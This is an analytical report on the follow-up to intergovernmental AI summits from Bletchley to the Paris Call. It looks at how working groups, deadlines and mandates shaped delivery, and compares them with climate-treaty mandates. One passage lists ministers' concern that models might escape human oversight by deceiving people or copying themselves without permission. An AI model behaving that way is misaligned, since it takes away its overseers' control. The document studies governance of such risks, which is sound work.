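# Working groups with deadlines as follow-up to intergovernmental AI summits

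## AI summits and the groups that carry on their work

An intergovernmental summit is a short meeting where heads of government or their ministers adopt a joint text and announce what they plan to do next. Governments have held four summits in the main series on artificial intelligence since November 2023, and a fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. Most summit promises take months or years to carry out. Governments can organise this work through a working group, a body they set up to do a stated task between high-level meetings. A working group is time-bound if its founders also set a date by which it must report or dissolve.

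Attendance at the AI summits grew from 28 states in 2023 to more than 100 by the Paris meeting of 2025, according to *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* by ORF, an Indian think tank. The dates of the first three summits below come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the New Delhi dates from Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, and the Geneva dates from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe what the summits produced in *For People, Planet, and Progress*.

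| Place | Date | Host | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI systems |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 companies |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with 57 states behind it but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom |
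| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, with 92 countries behind it |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet |

The United Arab Emirates will follow as host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

### What fits into two days

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration (UK government, 2023). On the second day, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and some of them agreed with AI companies that governments would test new models before release.

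A list follows of eight matters that the participants discussed and postponed. Several participants wanted to give the companies' voluntary commitments a legal basis. Others suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should test models early in training. They agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France. The points they had settled either recorded a shared view or started work that somebody was willing to begin. Much of what they postponed would have restricted what companies may do, and two days was too short to negotiate such restrictions.

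Governments mostly reach agreement before a summit begins. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated 10 February, eight days before the New Delhi summit opened. It runs from preamble to conclusion, with blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. Diplomats had already written the text, so the summit only had to supply the signatures and a deadline for each government to decide whether to sign.

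That date has some effect by itself. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, count the regular rhythm of meetings among the series' strengths. As an example, they cite Seoul, where governments got companies to promise to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) is less hopeful about the big meetings, which it considers too crowded and too full of competing agendas to advance international governance. It recommends developing solutions in smaller expert or regional gatherings, then using the large meetings to spread them.

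These two views are reasonably compatible, since a small group can produce something for a summit to receive. But choosing the group's members is difficult. Chatham House concedes that many international efforts have no chance of success without the United States and China, and neither is easy to recruit into a small group.

### Why attention falls afterwards

The British government that hosted the Bletchley summit left office in 2024. Its successor renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 a new American administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues see both changes as part of a wider move towards national security and innovation. Both bodies survived, but within two years their purpose had shifted from the one governments had in mind at Bletchley.

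Hosts also rotate, and each has its own interests. *The AI Action Summit*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, recounts how France chose to move away from the safety focus of the first two summits towards open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion. India organised its summit around development, and the New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety". *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes the process for choosing hosts as ad hoc and warns that participants cannot easily plan across several summits.

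The G20, a club of large economies whose presidency passes to a different country each year, has a longer record of the same trouble. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, lists the commitments that leaders made on each subject at each summit. From 2016 to 2021, they made 2, 22, 3, 13, 3 and 21 commitments on climate change. The variation partly reflects the total number of commitments at each summit, which reached 531 at Hamburg in 2017. But the totals for Osaka in 2019 and Riyadh in 2020 were similar, at 144 and 107, and climate commitments still fell from 13 to 3. The G20's own review of its first cycle of presidencies, which Kirton summarises, attributes part of the group's declining effectiveness to "insufficient continuity".

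Funding for a summit tends to end with the event. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs, and the Council says it wants partnerships and initiatives with an impact that lasts beyond the summit. A host can budget for a conference because one of its ministries is responsible for it, but work that continues after the next country takes over is harder to fit into anyone's budget.

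Above all, it is often nobody's job to take the next step. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out an agenda of shared research and national policies, but named no body to pursue it and gave no date beyond the hope of "meeting again in 2024". After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI undertook in *Building Momentum* to track what governments and companies had promised at all four summits. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), updating the earlier memo, found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

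Other business can push a process aside even when it has an owner. Digital matters made up 47% of the commitments that leaders of the G7, a smaller club of rich democracies, adopted in June 2025. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the share fell at the 2026 summit in Évian, largely because leaders made so many commitments overall and had wars and economic trouble to deal with. The G7 also has its own AI programme, the Hiroshima process, under which companies report on how they manage risk. Its reporting framework was updated in May 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders left the process out of their texts a month later.

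Still, governments do act on some of their promises after a summit. Researchers at the University of Toronto and their partners have checked a selection of the G20's priority commitments and found that members' average compliance is 71%. This measure is generous because it covers only priority commitments and gives half marks for work in progress, and some governments would have done these things anyway.

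### The parts of a working group

A time-bound working group has a mandate, a text that sets out its task, product, deadline, members and receiving body. The task is what the group must find out, write or build. The product is what it hands over at the end, such as a report, a draft agreement or a test method. The deadline is the date, set at the start, by which the group must report or dissolve. The members are the people or governments in the group. The receiving body is the summit, conference or organisation that must take up the product.

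The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which works under a mandate from the UN General Assembly, has all five. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. They assess the scientific evidence and report annually to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 member states. The panel delivered its first report to the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026.

Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the panel could finish a third report with no Dialogue left to receive it.

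At Bletchley, by comparison, the governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of the most capable systems. This commitment includes a task but none of the other four parts.

Four arrangements go by similar names and do different work:

- A negotiating group writes a text that governments must then accept. The Council of Europe's negotiators were working on the first intergovernmental treaty on AI when the Bletchley summit met.
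- An advisory group tells governments what experts know, or what the options are. Bengio's writing group for the "State of the Science" report is one.
- A technical group tests, measures or builds. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, bodies from nine countries and the European AI Office have worked together on safety research and testing.
- A roadmap with no group behind it is a published set of steps and dates that no joint body has the job of seeing through. The companies' promise at Seoul to present their risk frameworks in Paris is about the shortest possible case.

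A deadline affects each of these differently. Advisers who run short of time can publish what they have and record where they disagree; the UN panel issued its first assessment as a preliminary report. Technical staff can save time by running fewer tests. Negotiators have fewer options, because a text may be useless if one indispensable government rejects it, so they usually agree on something less substantial. If there is only a roadmap, the date may pass unnoticed because nobody was responsible for tracking it.

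### Do deadlines work, or do governments date the easy promises?

If most groups with a deadline deliver, the deadline may be the reason. But governments may also have set deadlines mainly where they already expected to agree, in which case the groups would have finished without one. This would be a selection problem, because the groups with deadlines would have differed from those without them before the deadlines were set.

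In a hypothetical example, a summit assigns twenty tasks. Ten are easy, such as writing a common glossary for safety tests, and governments will finish nine of them within a year whether or not the mandate sets a deadline. Ten are hard, such as setting rules on who may inspect a company's models, and governments will finish three. Ministers dislike missing deadlines in public, so they set them only for the easy tasks. A year later, an observer sees that governments finished nine of the ten tasks with deadlines and three of the ten without, and wrongly concludes that deadlines tripled the completion rate, when they had no effect.

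The same mistake can also make helpful deadlines look harmful. Ministers might expect easy tasks such as the glossary to get finished without deadlines, and set them only for the ten hard tasks, where they fear delays. Even if the deadlines raised the number of hard tasks finished from three to five, the observer would find five successes out of ten with a deadline and nine out of ten without.

The G20's record looks rather like this second version. Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* covers 277 commitments from summits between 2008 and 2018, using 5,407 assessments of how individual members performed. It controls for national income, the year and several other features of the summits and commitments. Commitments with a specific date had about 15% lower compliance than those without. Kirton and Rapson suggest that a date makes a commitment harder to meet, and they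 warn against treating their correlations as causes. Their model explains only about 7% of the variation in compliance, and it leaves out how difficult each commitment was, which would be the most useful thing to know.

The scoring may widen the gap, because a promise with no deadline can get half marks as a work in progress for a long time, while a missed deadline is obvious.

Other results from the same group of researchers suggest a different conclusion. Kirton's 2026 review lists short deadlines among the features associated with higher compliance on climate change, and deadlines among those associated with higher compliance on reform of the international financial institutions. Pirzada (2026), in *G7 France*, reports 76% compliance with G7 climate commitments that have a one-year or multiyear deadline, and urges leaders to set more such deadlines. *G7 France* puts the G7's average compliance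 across all subjects at 78%, about the same as for climate commitments with deadlines. But climate commitments may well be harder to meet than the average commitment, so the fair comparison is with climate commitments that have no deadline.

Kirton and Rapson found that compliance was 4.4% higher where G20 ministers had also met between summits on the same subject. They consider a causal link more plausible for these meetings than for deadlines, because ministers who meet can share information and coordinate, which is closer to what a working group does. The same selection problem applies, though, since governments are more likely to call a ministerial meeting on a subject they already care about.

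Governments can also meet a deadline by committing to less. The New Delhi text was nearly complete on time, and its signatories included China, Russia, and the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both declined to sign in Paris. But the draft of 10 February uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and governments only "take note" of or "recognize" most of the new initiatives. The number of signatures does not show whether the approaching summit pushed governments to agree or the drafters found wording that nobody would bother to object to.

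A deadline's effect is easier to judge when the date came from outside, such as from the expiry of an older treaty, because governments did not pick it to suit the difficulty of the task. It also helps to know how far apart governments were when the deadline was set, and what they achieved on similar tasks without one. If drafts and concessions cluster in the last weeks, the deadline probably had an effect, even if it only brought forward an agreement that would have come anyway. Any comparison should also count the groups that missed their deadlines, including those that finished late.

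## Taking stock of what earlier AI summits set up

The Seoul summit of May 2024 left three tasks due by the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Scientists would finish a report on the risks of advanced AI, sixteen companies would publish safety frameworks, and ministers hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds. The scientists finished in January. Six of the companies did everything they had promised, and another four did part of it. Governments still have no shared thresholds. All three tasks had the same deadline, so the deadline cannot explain their different results.

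### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began as the "State of the Science" report that governments backed at Bletchley Park. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. A government can therefore object to a finding through its panel member, but it cannot hold up publication.

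An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before the Seoul summit. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers looked forward to a final version before the Paris meeting. The final version was published in January 2025. One report a year was too slow to keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, so two updates were added that autumn. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), published on 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update* (2025), published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before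 the New Delhi summit.

The British government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat (the staff who prepare documents, organise meetings and keep records) in what is now the AI Security Institute. The report has survived the changes of government and summit host since Bletchley. It kept its chair and secretariat throughout, and always had another summit as a deadline.

The International AI Safety Report is also easier to produce than the work of many other groups, because it makes no policy recommendations. Its editions have come out on time, but their effect on what governments and companies do is hard to trace. Its second update recorded that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025. But many of those companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, so the increase can hardly be credited to the report. The update also described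 how well the frameworks work in practice as uncertain.

### The companies' safety frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

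No joint body was responsible for collecting or judging the frameworks, but the UK government arranged a checkpoint. This was a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, eleven weeks before the deadline, at which developers were to set out details of their frameworks. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues report in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that companies did share detailed updates there. They wrote the paper for GovAI, a research organisation that co-hosted the conference.

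Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog The Midas Project (2025) announced that its Seoul Commitment Tracker had found ten of the sixteen companies missing at least one part of the commitments. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU reports the tracker's count as six companies that met the commitments in full, four that met them in part and six that fell short.

The grades depend on one campaigning organisation's idea of a good framework, and it found even the better ones vague about their thresholds. It is easier to check whether a company published anything. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, the list included ten of the original sixteen companies, although xAI had published only a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing.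 IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR did not list either as a published policy. The two counts agree if the six failures in the tracker are the six companies missing from METR's list.

The IBM and Samsung cases show why someone has to be in charge of receiving the product. Each company could point to a document, and no official had the authority to say it was the wrong one.

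The deadline seems to have hurried some companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentions four companies that joined the commitments after Seoul, and two of these, Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks by March 2025. Twelve companies had published frameworks by then, and the total was the same in August. If the Safety Report counted roughly the same thing when it found that the number had more than doubled in 2025, most of the growth came either around the Paris summit or in the last months of the year. A cluster around the summit would suggest that the date mattered. But after it passed, companies without a framework had little reason to hurry, since the commitments were voluntary and contained no penalty for being late.

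Interest in joining also continued up to the Paris summit. The UK government added new signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

A company can also publish its framework on time and revise it later, because the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports on a July 2026 review for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The promise to stop was the most demanding part of the Seoul text. All four companies were on METR's list in March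 2025, so anyone who counted only published frameworks would record them as successes.

### The ministers' risk thresholds

The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out together where AI risks become severe. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, distinguished this from the companies' task, which was to decide how much risk would stop them from releasing a model.

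The ministers had already agreed on the abilities that worried them. A model might help terrorists or other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers still had to decide how much of such an ability is too much and how to measure it.

For example, governments might agree that a model crosses the threshold if biology students who use it complete a dangerous laboratory procedure twice as often as students who have only a search engine. This example is made up, but any real threshold would have similar consequences. A company whose model failed the test would have to act, and its government would have to decide what to do if the company refused. Countries that host large AI companies have more to lose from such a rule than other countries.

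According to the British press release, countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own commitment was much weaker. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Taken literally, a few draft ideas would have been enough, even if nobody adopted them. The statement also did not assign the drafting to any country, institute or official, or set an earlier deadline for a first draft, so nobody could miss a deadline before the summit.

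*AI risk thresholds*, a paper by the think tank CFG, proposed that countries use the Paris summit to take first steps together towards standardised thresholds, which suggests that they had made little progress by then.

The Paris summit, whose agenda the ministers at Seoul did not write, was a poor place to receive such proposals. Dennis and colleagues describe a programme of five tracks, with safety as one component of the track on trust. About 90 countries were invited, compared with about 30 governments at Seoul. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, telling the meeting, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

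The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes closed-door sessions in late 2025 in which participants were still exploring diplomatic routes to measurable, enforceable thresholds.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten countries and the EU also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), declaring a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for research on AI safety. They listed things the network's members might do, such as exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents, and creating tests and datasets together, but they didn't set a date or name a product.

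The network nevertheless formed quickly. By January 2025, eight months after Seoul, it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were not among the founders, while Kenya was a founder despite not having signed. Dennis and colleagues, who give this list, note that members were already testing models together. They hoped that the institutes would present results in Paris and commit to more regular public reporting.

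The institutes could start without a deadline because they were government-backed bodies with work of their own, and two of them could run a test together without asking the other eight. The ministers' thresholds had no comparable starting point, because two governments could not set a shared threshold on their own.

Because the network has no fixed product, though, nobody can say whether it is on schedule. It has also changed its name. The Paris Call of November 2026 refers to it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The word "safety" has gone, as it has from the names of the British and American institutes. The new name may simply describe the technical work that all the members can agree on, whatever their governments think about safety. A written task would make it easy to check whether the work has changed along with the name.

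### New Delhi's seven working groups

India organised the agenda of its summit around seven working groups, which it called chakras. Their subjects, as listed in PIB's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a guide from the Indian government's press office, were:

- skills and jobs
- social inclusion
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience and efficiency
- access to AI resources
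- economic development and social good

More than 100 countries took part in some way, but a country might have written half a text or joined a single call, so the total is weak evidence of who did the drafting. The groups worked for "several months", according to Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026), and the third day of the summit opened with discussions of their key deliverables.

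The groups had members, broad tasks and a firm deadline, and they had something to present when it arrived, though it is less clear what. The government's guide came out on 8 February, just over a week before the summit events began. It describes each group's aims in a sentence or two and then turns to Indian programmes. Under safe and trusted AI, for instance, it describes 13 Indian projects on responsible AI, the country's new AI safety institute and its national governance guidelines. The group's own aims were to strengthen governance capacity and help countries learn from each other. It would be hard to show that any group had failed to meet such broad aims.

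Unlike follow-up groups, these groups prepared for a summit, which was both their deadline and their audience. That helps because the host wants something to announce and will chase people who are late, but the audience left within days. According to the guide, the summit's outcomes are expected to guide policymakers, investors and industry leaders in the years ahead. However, the guide does not make anyone responsible for acting on those outcomes, and it does not oblige Switzerland, the next host, to take them up.

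Some activity continued after February. Digital India scheduled a session on 27 March for experts to answer questions about the summit's outcomes. Besides tracking earlier promises, Partnership on AI planned regular calls from the spring of 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. As a non-profit, it can remind governments of what they said in New Delhi, but it cannot reconvene their working groups or make a ministry answer. Follow-up therefore depends on which governments and organisations want to use the results.

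### The Paris Call of November 2026

The most recent promises come from outside the main summit series. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and some by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promise to establish a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a shared public repository. Under the declaration, developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will build mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments will offer whistleblowers secure channels for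 raising concerns.

Some of these promises are firmer than others. An outsider could check, country by country, whether governments offer whistleblowers a secure channel. The promise of outside testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could probably keep that promise without changing anything. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They could keep this promise even if they decided against a mechanism after exploring it.

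Although the signatories stress the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", they set no date for the framework, the standard format or the repository, and they make no group responsible for them. They recognise that the network of institutes can help make evaluations comparable, but do not ask it to produce anything.

Published versions of the Paris call differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and left the statement open to further endorsements. The later Dutch list, dated 10 November, has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging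 Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Japanese developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. A secretariat would presumably maintain a single text and list of signatories.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Stanciuc also reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

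The Paris Call is much weaker than what CeSIA has been asking for. In September 2025, CeSIA publicised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear limits to what AI may do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" (CeSIA, 2025). Seven weeks before that deadline, the Paris Call contains no shared limits. Developers promise to be able to shut a model down, but not to do so at any particular level of danger. In this respect, the Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

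There is a reasonable case for a modest text. Before the 2025 Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues warned that demanding too much too quickly could drive participants away, and suggested that locking in earlier commitments might matter more than strengthening them. Similarly, governments and companies can quickly sign a text like the Call, which has no dates or limits, and these can be added later. Meanwhile, the companies are on record as supporting outside evaluation, and critics can quote that back to them. The United Kingdom signed the Call, although it had rejected the Paris summit statement partly because it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance".

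The Paris Call's vaguer text did not attract more companies. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and Zhipu, signed at Seoul, where they agreed to deliver a fairly detailed product by a deadline. The Paris Call has nine signatories, only five of which had signed at Seoul. This makes it hard to argue that dates had to be left out to get companies to sign. It does not prove that dates are harmless, because politics had changed a lot in between, especially in Washington, and two host governments had organised the Seoul list as part of a full summit.

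Little has followed so far. On the evening of the meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the UK government wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. This would at least give the Call a forum for follow-up, though the signatories mention neither the G20 nor the Geneva summit in the text.

The text mentions several earlier initiatives, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments, and credits them with laying the groundwork for cooperation. It leaves out how many companies missed part of what they promised in Seoul. Governments seem to find it easier to write new declarations than to check whether earlier ones were followed. The text also refers to a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than twenty countries issued on 21 September. France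 did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, and held its own meeting seven weeks later.

### What the punctual work had in common

The work that arrived on time was the responsibility of people or organizations that could finish it without anyone else's consent. Bengio's team controlled the text of its report. Each company could write its own framework, and the institutes could begin testing in pairs. In New Delhi, the host needed results for its own summit and could decide what counted as a result. Although 27 governments and the EU backed the ministers' thresholds, no one was responsible for completing them.

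Having an owner was not enough to ensure that a task was done, though. All sixteen companies were free to write a framework, but six failed to produce one that counted. All had the same task and deadline, so the difference probably lay in how much each company wanted to do it, or how embarrassed it would be to arrive at the Paris summit without one.

The record of these summits cannot rule out that the thresholds were also not delivered because the work was difficult. They were the hardest of the Seoul tasks as well as the only one without an owner. They could have led to restrictions on particular models, whereas the Safety Report restricts nobody and a company can rewrite its own framework. If the ministers had asked the institutes for a draft by December 2024, the governments might still have rejected it, but it would be clear whether the problem was writing the thresholds or agreeing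 on them.

| Promise | Who was responsible | Date set | What appeared | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | Bengio's group, with a British secretariat | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Interim version in May 2024, full edition in January 2025 | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | The same group | Before the New Delhi summit of February 2026 | Key updates in October and November 2025, full edition on 3 February 2026 | Yes |
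| Company safety frameworks | Each of the 16 companies | Paris summit | Frameworks from ten companies by March 2025, one of them a draft; six companies met every part of the promise | Partly |
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds | 27 governments and the EU, with nobody in charge | Before the Paris summit | No shared thresholds | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | The institutes and their governments | None | Ten members and joint testing by January 2025; later a new name | No date to meet |
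| New Delhi working groups | India as host, with more than 100 countries taking part | New Delhi summit | Deliverables discussed at the summit, with no clear recipient afterwards | Yes |
| Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies, with nobody in charge | None | The declaration, and a reported British plan to take AI norms to the G20 | No date to meet |

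## Writing the mandate

The ministers at Seoul gave nobody a clear task on risk thresholds. Climate and ozone negotiators have more practice at writing mandates. Four that they wrote between 1995 and 2015 had quite different results, so a reader can trace particular phrases from the decision to the outcome.

Three of the mandates come from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. Its member governments, or parties, meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). The fourth comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under which governments phase out gases that damage the ozone layer.

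### Berlin, 1995: targets for some countries

Under the 1992 climate treaty, industrialised countries had agreed only to aim to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The parties met in Berlin in spring 1995 and concluded that this was "not adequate". Their decision, the Berlin Mandate (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its First Session*, 1995), set up a group, open to all parties, to prepare "a protocol or another legal instrument" with "quantified limitation and reduction objectives within specified time-frames" for industrialised countries. The group was to finish "as early as possible in 1997" so that the parties could adopt the result at their third session.

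Because of these phrases, delegates did not have to spend 1996 debating whether to write a legal text or whether it needed numbers. They still had to negotiate the size of the cuts, and the United States did not accept until mid-1996 that the targets should be binding.

The group could also work from a draft protocol with specific targets, which the Alliance of Small Island States had already submitted. At its first session, in August 1995, the group scheduled material for later meetings, including a report on new technologies for March 1996 and a summary of countries' own climate reports for that October, according to UNFCCC (1995).

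Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on schedule in December 1997. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Durban Climate Change Conference*, 2011).

Another clause of the mandate led to opposition in the US Senate. The parties had agreed to "not introduce any new commitments" for countries outside Annex I, the treaty's list of industrialised countries, because rich countries had produced most of the emissions so far and emissions per person in developing countries were still low. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound industrialised countries but not developing ones. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

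The Berlin Mandate clause dividing the world into two lists also outlasted the group. The economist Stavins argues that this division remained central to climate talks until 2011. By then, some countries were leaving the Kyoto system, and those that stayed produced a small and shrinking share of global emissions.

A mandate without the exclusion might never have passed, because the parties work by consensus and most are developing countries. The Berlin negotiators may therefore have had no better option. They got a treaty on time by leaving out countries whose emissions would later matter greatly.

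### Bali, 2007: an agenda for everything

The Kyoto Protocol's first emissions targets were due to expire in 2012, and governments had to decide what would follow. They divided the work between two groups. The first, set up in 2005, dealt with further targets under the Protocol, which the United States had not ratified. At Bali in December 2007, the parties added a second group on "long-term cooperative action" by all countries.

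The second group's mandate, the UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan*, begins a "comprehensive process" to reach "an agreed outcome". It has five headings: a shared vision, emission cuts, adaptation, technology and finance. The parties listed 22 further matters to consider under the last four. Each list begins with "inter alia", so delegates could add more.

The parties did not decide whether the outcome would be a treaty, and they left vague who would have to do what. The United States had wanted a single paragraph on action by all countries but got two similar ones, with "commitments or actions" for developed countries and "actions" for developing countries. *Bali High* (2007), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the first paragraph "less categorical than the Berlin Mandate".

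The Bali text is, however, more detailed than the Berlin one on procedure. It sets a timetable of four meetings in 2008, a rule for rotating the chair between rich and poor countries, a progress report after one year and a final deadline at the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. The group could follow all of this without getting closer to an agreement. At the end of 2008, halfway to the deadline, delegates were still working out what they were supposed to produce. A UNFCCC decision welcomed the group's intention to "shift into full negotiating mode in 2009" and its invitation for further proposals on the "content and form of the agreed outcome".

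Having two groups made it easier for a government to hold back in one until it saw what others would offer in the other. As late as 2011, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Kyoto group was preoccupied with the conditions that industrialised countries had set for accepting new targets.

Neither group finished at Copenhagen. On the evening of 18 December 2009, a smaller set of governments, including the major economies, reached a political deal called the Copenhagen Accord and brought it to the full conference. Some developing countries objected that the process had been undemocratic, and after 13 hours of debate the conference agreed only to "take note" of the Accord. Over 140 countries later expressed support for it, and more than 80 supplied targets or planned actions.

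The parties extended the Bali group's mandate in 2009, 2010 and 2011. The group finished its work at Doha in December 2012, three years late, with a UNFCCC text titled "Agreed outcome pursuant to the Bali Action Plan". The original mandate was worded loosely enough for that title to be accurate.

The group did achieve some things. Governments used its work at Cancún in 2010 to create the Green Climate Fund and new bodies for adaptation and technology. A country could accept these institutions without first accepting a target. The first item on the Bali list was a long-term global goal for emissions, and in 2011 the parties could agree only to "continue to work towards identifying" one, according to UNFCCC's *Outcome of the work of the Ad Hoc Working Group*.

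### Durban, 2011: one group for all countries

The next mandate was a trade, and Bodansky (2012) describes each party's position in *The Durban Platform Negotiations*, a paper for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements. The European Union, the small islands and the poorest countries wanted talks on a binding agreement that would include every country. In return, the EU would accept a second round of Kyoto targets, which the large developing countries had demanded. The United States would discuss a legal outcome only if the terms were the same for developing countries. China would accept legal commitments only after 2020, and India resisted any new binding instrument.

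The last dispute was over the wording of one option in the mandate. Between 20 and 30 parties had spent days and nights in closed talks on a draft with three possible products: a protocol, another legal instrument or "a legal outcome" (TWN's *Durban Update No. 25* (2011)). A huddle on the conference floor settled the dispute at 3 a.m., nearly 30 hours after the scheduled end, according to the climate think tank C2ES (2011). India and the EU changed "a legal outcome" to "an agreed outcome with legal force".

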